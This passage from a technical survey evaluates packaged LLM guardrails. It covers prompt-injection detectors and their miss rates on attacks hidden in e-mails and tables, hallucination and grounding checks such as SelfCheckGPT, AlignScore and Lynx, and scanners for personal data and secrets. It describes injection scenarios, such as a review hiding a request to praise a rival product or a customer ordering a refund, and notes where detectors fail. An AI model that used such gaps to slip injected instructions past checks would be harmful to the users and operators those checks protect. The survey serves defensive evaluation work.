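| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

Mozilla.ai concluded that only PIGuard performed well on both kinds of attack. PIGuard has by far the best balance of the four models, but it flags a quarter of harmless prompts, which would make it hard to use in a public chatbot. This is easy to overlook in the F1 score, which doesn't count the harmless prompts that a detector lets through. F1 also rises when attacks make up a larger share of the test. The table test had two attacks for every harmless prompt and the e-mail test had one, so PIGuard's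 F1 rose even though its recall fell slightly.

Detection depended heavily on the format of the input. Sentinel had the best F1 on e-mails but missed 98% of the injections in tables. Protect AI's model also lost nearly all its recall on tables, and even on e-mails its F1 was lower than that of a program that flags everything.

Every e-mail and table in the test contained an attack, while all the harmless examples were chatbot prompts from WildGuardMix. A detector could therefore do well by treating anything that looks like an e-mail as an attack. The results could also understate a detector's accuracy, because WildGuardMix comes from safety research and its harmless prompts may be more suspicious than a company's ordinary mail. The test doesn't measure how many normal e-mails PIGuard would block. A fairer test would run each detector on the same e-mails with and without the hidden instruction.

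PIGuard had another advantage, because Li and Liu's training data included 558 attacks from BIPIA's training portion. Mozilla.ai used the test portion, so PIGuard's training probably didn't include the same examples, but it did include others of the same kind. In Li and Liu's test on BIPIA, PIGuard caught 68% of the attacks, well below the 94% and 96% that Mozilla.ai measured.

### False alarms on NotInject

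Mozilla.ai has also run NotInject, using version 0.7.4 of any-guardrail. The results are on its documentation pages *Deepset*, *Jasper*, *PIGuard* and *Prompt Guard 2*, along with scores on two sets of attacks. One set comes from the company deepset and the other from Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. An asterisk marks a score that Mozilla.ai flags as contaminated.

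| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | 95% confidence interval | F1 on the deepset data | Recall on Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | 84.2% | 76% to 90% | 0.98* | 92% |
| Deepset | 70.5% | 61% to 79% | 0.99* | 88% |
| PIGuard | 8.4%* | 4% to 16% | 0.80 | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.2% | 1% to 9% | 0.24 | 97% |

Mozilla.ai doesn't state how many sentences it used, but all four rates are multiples of 1/95, which would mean the detectors flagged 80, 67, 8 and 3 of 95 sentences. The sample could be a larger multiple of 95, but only if all four counts shared a common factor, so Mozilla.ai most likely used 95 sentences, just over a quarter of the full set. The confidence intervals are calculated on the assumption that these 95 were chosen at random. Jasper and Deepset clearly raise far more false alarms than the other two, but PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 differ by only five sentences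 and their intervals overlap.

Li and Liu found that the Deepset model flagged about 95% of all 339 sentences, with similar rates for one, two and three trigger words. The 95% figure is well outside the interval around Mozilla.ai's 70.5%, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The two teams must have used different model versions, settings or ways of preparing the text.

Prompt Guard 2 has the lowest false positive rate and by far the lowest F1 on the deepset data. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* reports that this test set has 116 texts. All four F1 scores are consistent with 60 of those texts being attacks, with Prompt Guard 2 catching 8 of them and raising no false alarms. Its recall would then be about 13%, compared with 97% on Gandalf. Meta's narrow definition of an attack is the most likely reason for the difference.

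### What counts as an attack

Prompt Guard 2 flags a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a broader task, with separate labels for harmless texts, jailbreaks and injections. Its Hugging Face page, *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives a polite request to recommend one product over all others as an example of an injection. Such a request could be an attack in a product review that a language model reads, but it might be a normal instruction from a user. Meta dropped the injection label in version 2 because it found the category "too broad to be useful".

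A low recall on another company's test set can therefore mean that the two companies disagree about what an attack is. The developers of these models describe their targets quite differently:

| Detector | Intended target |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's random forest | Jailbreaks |
| Protect AI version 2 | Prompt injections in English, excluding jailbreaks |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Jailbreaks and injections that explicitly override instructions |
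| PIGuard | Prompt injections |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Harmful content |

Test sets vary just as much. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) sorts public collections by type, including plain questions, role-play, machine-generated attacks and descriptions of harmful behaviour. A high score on one type is weak evidence of a high score on another. In Li and Liu's tests, the detection rate of Protect AI's version 2 averaged 48.6% across two benchmarks, but it was 88.5% on PINT, an injection benchmark from the security company Lakera, and only 8.7% on BIPIA, where the attacks are hidden in other material.

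Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails* catalogue groups detectors for jailbreaks, injections in user prompts and injections in documents under "Prompt Injection", but for the online shop these are three separate risks. A customer could talk the assistant into playing a character without rules or order it to approve a refund, and a product review could contain a hidden request to praise a rival's kettle. Protect AI's version 2 is built to detect the refund order but not the role-play. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch both, but it could miss the request in the review if that request is polite and doesn't tell the assistant to ignore anything.

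## What remains of hallucination research in the packaged grounding checks?

The packaged hallucination checks keep the main ideas of the research and, in some cases, the researchers' trained models. They most often lose detail, because several give one verdict on a whole answer where the original method scored each sentence.

"Hallucination" covers two problems that need different tests. An answer can go beyond the documents the model received, as the shop assistant's promise of 60 days did, and grounding checks test for this. If there are no documents, software can ask the model the same question again and compare the answers, on the assumption that made-up answers vary more than learned ones. But a consistent answer can still be false, because a model that has learned an outdated returns period may repeat it every time.

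### Natural language inference

Both tests often use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. Researchers call the given text the premise and the text being tested the hypothesis. For example, the premise might be "Customers can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery."

| Hypothesis | Relation to the premise |
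|---|---|
| A customer can return an unused kettle ten days after delivery. | Follows |
| The return period is 60 days. | Contradicts |
| The shop pays for return postage. | Neutral |

NLI can test whether a document supports an answer, with the document as the premise and a sentence from the answer as the hypothesis. According to *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), Maynez and colleagues used an NLI model in 2020 to check whether machine-written summaries contradicted their sources. A grounding check should usually also flag neutral sentences, which the document neither supports nor contradicts, because a customer could rely on an answer that promises free postage the shop never offered.

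### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues wanted to detect hallucinations without a database of facts or the model's internal probabilities, which model providers often hide. Their method generates 20 more answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough to vary them, and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer.

The researchers tried five ways to make the comparison. In the NLI version, the new answer is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. The NLI model gives a raw score z₁ for "follows" and z₂ for "contradicts", and the researchers ignore its score for "neutral":

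P(contradiction) = exp(z₂) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

The sentence's hallucination score is the average of this probability over the 20 new answers. In the prompt version, an LLM judge checks separately whether each new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that 12 of the 20 new answers did not support the sentence.

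The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained an error. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column counts only sentences that GPT-3 made up entirely, and excludes passages in which every sentence was made up.

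| Method | Sentences with any error | Made-up sentences in better passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The last column is closer to conditions in a real application, since current models seldom get most of their sentences wrong. The method still helps under those conditions, but its precision is much lower.

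### NVIDIA's "slight variation"

NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the self-check for hallucination in NeMo Guardrails as "a slight variation" of SelfCheckGPT. The package generates extra answers and prompts a language model to judge whether the original agrees with them. All the extra answers go into a single slot in NVIDIA's prompt, so the check needs only one call to that model.

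| | SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra answers | 20 | 2 by default |
| Text judged | Each sentence | Whole answer |
| Result | Score from 0 to 1 for each sentence | One yes or no |
| Judge calls for a five-sentence answer | 100 | 1 |

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about a kettle and the search finds no product page. The model answers from memory in five sentences. It gets the capacity, material, cable length and automatic switch-off right, but gives the guarantee as ten years instead of two. Suppose the model then answers the same question 20 more times. Twelve of the new answers fail to support the ten-year guarantee, and for each true sentence, one of the 20 fails to support it.

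The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT scores each true sentence 0.05 and the false guarantee 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the guarantee.

NeMo Guardrails generates two new answers. Each has a 40% chance of repeating the ten-year guarantee, so both repeat it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, leaving no disagreement for the judge to detect. In the other 84%, the judge has to give one verdict on an answer that is four-fifths consistent. Under NVIDIA's sample prompt, the judge must decide whether the answer is "in agreement with the context", but the prompt has no instructions for partial agreement. If the verdict reflects the overall impression, the answer passes and the guarantee reaches the customer. Averaging the SelfCheckGPT scores over the whole answer would hide the error in the same way, because the average is only 0.16.

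A strict judge would catch the guarantee more often, but it would also block good answers whenever one of the new answers differed in a minor detail.

Using fewer extra answers probably weakens the check less than judging the whole answer at once. When Manakul and colleagues ranked passages by accuracy with the prompt version, the correlation with human rankings was 78.3 (out of 100) with 20 extra answers and 76.4 with four. But their passages averaged eight sentences, so even four extra answers gave 32 separate judgments per passage. NeMo Guardrails gets only one judgment per answer, so it collects much less information, even though its idea and prompt differ only slightly from theirs.

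The saving is large, however. Generating twenty extra answers and making 100 judge calls would be far too slow and expensive for a live customer chat, even if many ran in parallel. Manakul and colleagues called the prompt version computationally heavy and suggested the NLI version as the practical compromise.

NVIDIA includes a program for evaluating the check, *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_hallucination*. It also generates two extra answers per question, then reports how many questions it flagged. To measure recall or the false positive rate, a developer must label the answers by hand.

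### AlignScore

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) is a model trained to check grounding. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works and where it fails. Zha and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model of the same type as DeBERTa. They converted datasets from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation, into pairs of a context and a claim, each labelled for how well the two match. This gave them 4.7 million training examples, many more than NLI collections alone could supply.

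To score an answer, AlignScore splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It compares every sentence with every chunk, keeps the best match for each sentence, and averages the results. For an answer with m sentences:

score = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ a(cᵢ, sⱼ)

Here a(cᵢ, sⱼ) is the model's estimate that chunk i supports sentence j. Splitting the document lets a small model handle texts of any length. But a true sentence can score badly if it combines facts from two chunks, such as a general returns period and an exception for sale items many pages later. According to *Verify with Caution* (2025), two versions of MiniCheck, a newer family of small grounding detectors, also need documents split into chunks.

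Wang and colleagues tested AlignScore on 33 datasets in four groups. The table gives the AUC, this time for ranking supported texts above unsupported ones. LIM-RA is their improved version of AlignScore.

| Group of datasets | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC (summaries) | 82.9 | 87.6 |
| TRUE (summaries, dialogue, paraphrase, fact verification) | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| SummEdits (summaries with inserted errors) | 80.6 | 84.6 |
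| LLMR (language-model responses) | 68.5 | 73.2 |

AlignScore did worst on responses from language models, the text a guardrail package has to check. Wang and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, and they reported lower scores for AlignScore than its creators did.

Their examples of individual failures are more worrying for the shop, because returns policies and price lists are full of numbers and names. AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct claim that mountains are typically "2,000 ft" high, and 0.02 to the same claim without the comma. It also gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze".

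Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so a program generated wrong ones for AlignScore's training set, and some of these turned out to be right. LIM-RA's training data was cleaned and had about a tenth as many examples, with added examples of altered names and numbers. NeMo Guardrails still offers the original AlignScore.

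### The 0.5 rule in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails uses AlignScore's published weights. According to NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, the model normally runs on a separate server, where a check takes about 220 milliseconds on average. With the model loaded in the application's own memory, a check takes about 45 milliseconds. NVIDIA considers this much faster than asking a language model. By default, the server loads only the smaller "base" model, but the sample configuration points to the large one. A developer who leaves both unchanged will therefore request a model that the server hasn't loaded.

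The package refuses to give an answer that scores below 0.5. If the server uses AlignScore's normal scoring on the whole answer, this threshold combines badly with the average. Suppose AlignScore gives supported sentences 0.95 and unsupported ones 0.05. The results for an answer of five sentences would be:

| Unsupported sentences | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Passes |
| 1 | 0.77 | Passes |
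| 2 | 0.59 | Passes |
| 3 | 0.41 | Refused |

With these scores, an answer fails only if more than half of its sentences are unsupported. AlignScore would score the promise of 60 days as unsupported, but the answer would still pass because of its four correct sentences about packaging and postage. The original method scores each sentence, so a developer could refuse any answer whose lowest score falls below the threshold. That would catch the promise of 60 days, but it would also cause more false alarms from missing commas.

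The package applies the same rule to its other fact-checking method, an LLM judge. The judge reads the retrieved passages and the whole answer and replies "yes" or "no", which the package converts to 1.0 or 0.0. NVIDIA explains that the check returns a number only to match methods such as AlignScore. Thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 therefore give the same results, so a developer can't reduce refusals by lowering the threshold.

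If the judge is a reasoning model, it may use up its token limit (1,024 by default) before it reaches a verdict. The package then returns 0.0 and blocks the answer, regardless of what the documents contain.

After adding either fact-checking method to the list of output checks, the developer must also set a variable, `$check_facts`, to true before each answer that needs checking. The LLM judge's published flow sets it back to false once the check starts. Checking only selected answers saves time on greetings and small talk, but if the developer forgets the variable, the application looks protected and never checks an answer. The SelfCheckGPT variation works similarly, with one variable that makes it replace a suspect answer with "I don't know the answer to that" and another that lets the answer through with a warning.

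### Lynx

Lynx is a language model that Patronus AI trained to recognise hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. Ravi and colleagues introduced it in 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes Lynx as better at recognising these hallucinations than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both of which are now old.

NVIDIA's *Patronus Lynx Integration* says that Lynx checks whether the documents contain the answer's information, and whether the answer adds anything to the documents or contradicts them. NeMo Guardrails gives Lynx a prompt containing the question, the documents and the answer, and uses the weights as Patronus AI released them. Developers can also run a compressed copy of the smaller Lynx model on a personal computer, but NVIDIA gives no figures for how compression affects accuracy.

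Lynx can write an explanation along with its verdict, and the package extracts both, but the standard flow uses only the verdict. The customer sees only "I don't know the answer to that", although the explanation might have identified the false returns period and allowed a correction. If the package can't find a verdict in the output, it treats the answer as a hallucination and blocks it. Unlike the two fact-checking methods, the published Lynx flow runs on every answer without a variable having to be set.

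Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, criticise giving a whole response a single label, because it doesn't help anyone find or correct the error. They trained a model to quote the evidence, name the type of error and write a correction. On their own test, it named the right category in 92% of cases, averaged over the types of error, compared with 65% for the best general model. However, that test used the same methods for inserting errors as the training data. On FRANK, an outside collection with different scoring, their model scored 77.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 77.1%, so the explanations are a clearer benefit than the accuracy.

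### Provenance validators and FactualConsistency

Guardrails AI offers three "provenance" validators that compare an answer with a source text, using embeddings, an NLI model or an LLM judge. Their Hub descriptions don't name a paper, but all three kinds of comparison were common in research before the package existed. An experiment by Manakul and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the three rank. The researchers turned SelfCheckGPT into a grounding check by replacing the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

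| Comparison with the Wikipedia paragraph | Sentences with any error | Correlation with human ranking of passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 81.3 | 55.8 |
| NLI | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| LLM judge | 93.6 | 86.1 |

The first row is only an approximation, because BERTScore compares embeddings of single tokens and the validator may compare larger units. Both probably share the same weakness, since embeddings measure whether two texts are about the same thing. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 60 days to return it" are about the same thing, but an NLI model is trained to classify such a pair as a contradiction.

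The NLI and LLM rows are also higher on passage ranking than the corresponding results with 20 extra answers, where the prompt version reached 78.3. A relevant document is better evidence than agreement among the model's own answers, and using it takes fewer calls.

According to its description, Provenance NLI removes hallucinations from the text, which implies that it judges parts of an answer separately. That makes it closer to the research than NeMo Guardrails, which gives one verdict on the whole answer. But if the validator deletes the promise of 60 days, the customer gets an answer about packaging and postage with no returns period. A fourth validator, Wiki Provenance, uses Wikipedia as its source, so it could check a claim about who invented the kettle but not one about the shop's policy.

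LLM Guard's FactualConsistency scanner used the same text classifier as the scanners for banned topics and refusals. The classifier was probably a natural language inference (NLI) model, because NLI can do all three jobs. To find a banned topic, for example, the software can test whether the message entails "This text is about religion." If the classifier was an NLI model, LLM Guard kept the basic NLI test but used a general-purpose model, without the additional training data that distinguishes AlignScore.

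Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails* catalogue for any-guardrail lists one hallucination detector, which works on tokens or short spans of text. It could mark just the words "60 days" in the kettle answer. Research on such detectors depends on data with labels for individual words, such as RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes LettuceDetect as a token-level detector trained on RAGTruth. The paper makes no direct comparison with LettuceDetect or MiniCheck because the systems differ in training data, test settings and metrics.

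### Grounding detectors in recent tests

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) compares several of these methods on four question-and-answer datasets. The table gives the AUC for whole answers. An asterisk means the detector was trained on other examples from the same dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NLI model (DeBERTa) | 53.3 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
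| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 61.1 | 74.2 | 83.4 | 68.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 63.1 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| LettuceDetect | 91.9* | 65.8 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| RAGognizer | 87.4 | 94.9* | 90.4 | 72.7 |

An AUC of 50 is no better than chance, so the plain NLI model was almost useless on RAGTruth. It did much better in another test with questions about well-known subjects, reaching 93.4 when the supplied text contradicted what the language model had learned in training. NLI can therefore be adequate for short, direct factual claims but fail on longer answers drawn from several web pages.

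LettuceDetect shows how much a trained detector can depend on data similar to its training data. It scored highest on RAGTruth, but its score fell by 15 to 31 points on other data. A developer who chose it for its RAGTruth score could find that it performs much worse on their own documents.

RAGognizer, the researchers' own system, had the best average. It reads a language model's internal activity, which a developer who rents the model can't see, so the researchers ran a small open model over the finished answers and read its activity instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the RAGognize data, and one person checked a sample of 100 answers.

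Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared SelfCheckGPT with an LLM judge and a Mistral model they trained for the task. They used RAGTruth and their own collection, TRIVIA+, which has much longer documents and labels from several people for each answer. The false positive rates and the bottom row are calculated from their figures.

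| Detector | RAGTruth: recall | RAGTruth: false positives | RAGTruth: F1 | TRIVIA+: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, three generations | 92% | about 73% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 86% | about 20% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Trained Mistral model | 70% | about 9% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.52 |

On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT flagged nearly three quarters of the good answers and did little better than flagging everything. The researchers had already chosen the threshold with the best F1, so adjusting it would not improve that score. But the test may be unfair to the original method, which is meant to compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model. Here, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to have written the comparison answers, while older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote the answers being tested.

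All the detectors did worse on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and SelfCheckGPT's fell from 0.74 to 0.51. A shop's full terms and conditions would easily exceed 5,000 characters.

Their results also cast doubt on tests with artificial errors. The trained Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose creators had told a model to write wrong answers, but it never exceeded 0.67 on errors that models had made without being told to.

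The largest current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard with 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. It scores detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that five models released in 2026 held the top five places in mid-November, with averages of 78.5% to 79.5%. Their system, which combines three models, scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes it, but they finalized the system before the test and ran it once.

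Even systems at the top of this leaderboard make many mistakes. Two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If one claim in ten were unsupported, such a model would catch 67 errors in 1,000 claims and wrongly flag 99 true ones, so about 40% of its flags would be correct. Results also vary widely by subject. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, the leading systems all scored around 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

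GauntletScore also contains a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. Such a rule would be easy to add to a packaged check and would catch the 60 days.

In these comparisons, newer methods outperform AlignScore and plain NLI. LIM-RA beat AlignScore within a year using the same general approach, and Bai and colleagues report that MiniCheck improved further on earlier methods. MiniCheck also beat the plain NLI model on all four of Ridder and colleagues' datasets. SelfCheckGPT is a poor choice when documents are available but is still useful when there are none. Lynx is harder to rank because Ridder and colleagues list it among existing detectors but give no score for it.

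The LLM judge has held up best over time. RAGTruth found in 2024 that judges did worse than trained detectors, but in tests by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, the judge was competitive with the trained model. They attribute the change to better language models and a carefully written prompt. Adding examples to the prompt or running it through an automatic prompt improver did not consistently improve results. A developer who uses the judge in NeMo Guardrails can switch to a newer model by changing one line of configuration, while AlignScore's weights date from 2023. However, these comparisons did not include NVIDIA's sample prompt, which is only a few sentences long.

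## Where do the scanners for personal data and secrets come from?

Most of the technology in these scanners comes from data-loss prevention, the older practice of stopping confidential information from leaving a company. All three packages can use Microsoft's Presidio to find personal data, and LLM Guard and Guardrails AI use Yelp's detect-secrets to find passwords and access keys. Both tools predate ChatGPT by more than four years.

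### Card patterns, checksums and names in the news

Data-loss prevention works best on identifiers with a fixed form. An e-mail security appliance from Cisco recognises a 15-digit American Express number by its first two digits, 34 or 37, and its grouping into four, six and five digits. The appliance then applies the Luhn checksum. The last digit of every card number is chosen so that the whole number passes this test:

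1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Add up all the digits, counting a 16 as 1 + 6.
3. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10.

In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes. Changing any one digit would make it fail. A random number passes one time in ten, so the checksum removes about 90% of the strings that only look like card numbers.

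Names have no checksum, so scanners find them with named-entity recognition (NER), a technique developed in information extraction, the field that turns running text into database entries. One NER model that LLM Guard used in 2023 has "conll03" in its name, after a 2003 research competition on finding people, places and organisations in news articles. Such a model has far fewer clues when a customer types "its john doe again" than when it processes edited, capitalised news text.

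Presidio finds personal data by combining patterns, checksums and named-entity recognition (NER). Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to May 2018 and lists "data-loss-prevention" among its topics. According to the project, its developers work in a Microsoft engineering team that helps customers with technical problems, and they kept meeting customers who struggled to handle private data. *Presidio*, an early description of the software, includes periodic scans of cloud storage, databases and data streams.

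### How Presidio reaches a verdict

Presidio runs a set of recognisers over a text, each responsible for one or more kinds of personal data. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* explains that a recogniser can use rules, a trained model or both. For each match, the recogniser returns the type of data, its position in the text and a confidence score.

A pattern recogniser begins with a regular expression and a starting score. It can then validate the match, for example with the Luhn checksum, and a match that passes gets the maximum score of 1.0. The recogniser can also have a list of context words, such as "phone", which raise the score when they appear nearby. Presidio compares the dictionary forms of words, so "phoned" counts as "phone", but its standard version can't use phrases as context.

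Suppose a customer of the online shop writes, "I'm John Doe, I paid with 4111 1111 1111 1111, and order 212-555-5555 hasn't come." The order number has the same form as the phone number in Microsoft's sample code. In the table, the score of 1.0 follows Presidio's rule for checksums, and the other scores are illustrative.

| Text | Evidence | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe | NER model | 0.85 | Person |
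| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Card pattern (0.3), then a valid checksum | 1.0 | Card number |
| 212-555-5555 | Phone pattern, no context word | 0.4 | Phone number |

Microsoft sets Presidio's default threshold at 0, so it returns all three matches. If the application masks them, the assistant can't identify the customer's order. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the order number unmasked, but it would also miss a real phone number without a nearby word to raise its score.

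The word "order" makes no difference here, because context words only raise scores. In "Please phone me about order 212-555-5555", the word "phone" would make the scanner more likely to mistake the order number for a phone number. The developer could add a rule that rejects anything in the shop's order format, but the scanner would then miss phone numbers in that format.

Checksums can cause false positives. If the shop used random 16-digit order numbers beginning with 4, about one in ten would pass the Luhn test and score 1.0 as a card number, regardless of the surrounding words.

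The scores are also less precise than they look. Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* builds a recogniser for numbers that finds "510" in "I live in 510 Broad st." and gives it a score of 0.5. Whoever wrote the rule chose that figure, so it doesn't mean that half of such finds are correct, and it isn't on the same scale as a trained model's output. Microsoft advises developers to test each recogniser on representative data before adding it.

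### Presidio in the three packages

Protect AI's *Anonymize Scanner* describes LLM Guard's scanner as built on Presidio's analyser, with extra patterns for items such as e-mail addresses disguised as "john.doe[AT]protectai[DOT]com". On its Hub, Guardrails AI says Detect PII also uses Presidio. NeMo Guardrails has a built-in rail for sensitive data, and Red Hat confirms that this rail uses Presidio for detection. A weakness in one of Presidio's standard patterns can therefore affect all three packages, although developers can add recognisers or change the NER model.

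The packages differ more in how they handle what they detect. Red Hat's sample configuration for NeMo Guardrails blocks a message that says only "My name is John Smith", so a shop that copied it would refuse to answer a customer who introduced himself. LLM Guard replaces the name and lets the message through.

Protect AI changed the choice of NER models several times, as Protect AI's *Changelog* records:

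| Release | Change to the personal-data scanners |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | General English model from spaCy, a language-processing library |
| October 2023 | Choice of models, including one trained to find personal data |
| November 2023 | Support for NER models from the Transformers library |
| December 2023 | Removal of the model trained on the 2003 news data |
| March 2024 | Two models from AI4Privacy, a project on personal data |
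| April 2024 | Another model trained to find personal data |

Newer additions tend to be models trained specifically on personal data, but the scanner's documentation still lists a general NER model, bert-base-NER, as its "top pick". The changelog calls some of the new models more accurate but gives no figures.

GLiNER is a more recent addition from NER research. Older NER models can find only the entity types they were trained on. GLiNER takes a list of labels along with the text and scores how well each span fits each label, so a developer can search for "medical record number" without training a new model. Presidio accepts outside NER models, so the Hub's Presidio Gliner PII validator probably uses GLiNER for names and other free-form details and keeps Presidio's patterns for the rest.

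Presidio has also changed since the packages adopted it. Its changelog lists a recogniser that runs NER models from Hugging Face directly, and another for clinical terms. The documentation for Presidio 2.2.362 adds optional recognisers that prompt a language model. NVIDIA combines NER with a language model in a separate product for cleaning datasets. NVIDIA's *Introducing NeMo Anonymizer* describes using the language model to find indirect references that weren't in an NER model's training data. "The only dentist in the village" would be one, since it can identify a person without naming them.

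### Masking a prompt and restoring the answer

When LLM Guard's Anonymize scanner moves a name to the vault, it leaves a numbered placeholder in the prompt, so John Doe becomes [REDACTED_PERSON_1]. The model might then answer, "Sorry about the delay, [REDACTED_PERSON_1]." According to Protect AI's *Deanonymize Scanner*, a second scanner puts the name back by ordinary text replacement.

That replacement works only if the model copies the placeholder exactly. A model might write "[Redacted_Person_1]", drop the brackets, or translate the label while answering in French. The customer then sees the damaged placeholder. In December 2023 Protect AI added a choice of matching strategies to the scanner. In similar code from LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, such strategies include exact, case-insensitive, and fuzzy matching.

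Fuzzy matching can cause a worse error. The placeholders [REDACTED_PERSON_1] and [REDACTED_PERSON_2] differ in one of 19 characters, so a matcher that tolerates one wrong character could mistake one for the other and put another customer's name into the answer. A safer matcher would ignore differences in brackets and capitals but require the right number.

The scanner can also replace real details with invented ones, such as changing John Doe to Peter Grant, so that the prompt still reads naturally. But if the model shortens the name to "Mr Grant", an exact search for "Peter Grant" won't find it. The real name is then not restored, and the customer gets an apology addressed to Mr Grant.

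Placeholders can also cause problems in longer conversations. tianpan.co's *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through* (2026) points out that they do little harm when a model only has to sort a support ticket into a category. But an agent that works in several steps has to know whether two mentions refer to the same person. If the software gives Sarah Chen a new random label in each message, the agent loses track of her. Numbered placeholders avoid this as long as the application keeps the same vault and numbering throughout the conversation. If numbering restarted with every message, [REDACTED_PERSON_1] could be the customer in one turn and the courier in the next.

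The term "Anonymize" also overstates what the cycle does. *OPENAI Privacy Filter Reversible* (2026), which describes a similar tool built on an OpenAI model, calls the result "recoverable pseudonymization". Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, pseudonymised data is still personal data, and the vault needs as much protection as the original records.

The text left after masking can still identify someone. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails* demonstrates LLM Guard on a court document in which Jane Doe is injured on 15 July 2023 at a factory at 123 Industrial Way, Springfield. The scanner masks her name, but Protect AI's documentation does not include street addresses in its list of personal data types, and anyone who worked at the factory could identify her from the place and date. The sample code also exempts the name "John Doe" from masking, so a company that used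 it unchanged would send the name of any customer called John Doe to the model provider.

### Passwords, keys and hidden instructions

LLM Guard's first scanner for personal data also looked for secrets. In August 2023 Protect AI removed those patterns and moved secret detection to a separate scanner. Protect AI's *Secrets Scanner* uses detect-secrets, which Yelp wrote to keep passwords and keys out of program code. The detect-secrets repository dates from December 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms. The Hub's validator uses the same library and replaces any secrets it finds with asterisks. It dates from February 2024, according to Guardrails AI's *Secrets Present*. LLM Guard can hide a secret completely, show part of it, or replace it with a hash, a code computed from the original.

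The library looks for secrets in two ways. Some keys have a recognisable form, such as the access tokens for Amazon's cloud or GitHub, and patterns can find them. For others, the library measures how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, calculated from the share p of each character in the string:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A string of identical characters has an entropy of 0. A random key of 32 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and letters a to f) typically has about 3.7 bits per character, close to the maximum of 4. The password "kettle42" has 2.5. No eight-character string can exceed 3, even if every character is different, so an entropy test finds long machine-made keys much more easily than the short passwords people invent. Harmless strings can look just as random, so a programmer who pastes in the identifier of a code change, or a customer who pastes in a long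 tracking code, could also set off the test.

Red Hat's example for NeMo Guardrails uses a cruder method, a regular expression that blocks any message containing the word "password", "secret" or "token". It would block "How do I reset my password?" but allow "I log in with kettle42", which reveals a customer's password.

The Hub's Detect System Prompt Leakage validator addresses a risk specific to language models, which is that users may try to make a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). It does its fuzzy matching with rapidfuzz, a general-purpose library for comparing strings.

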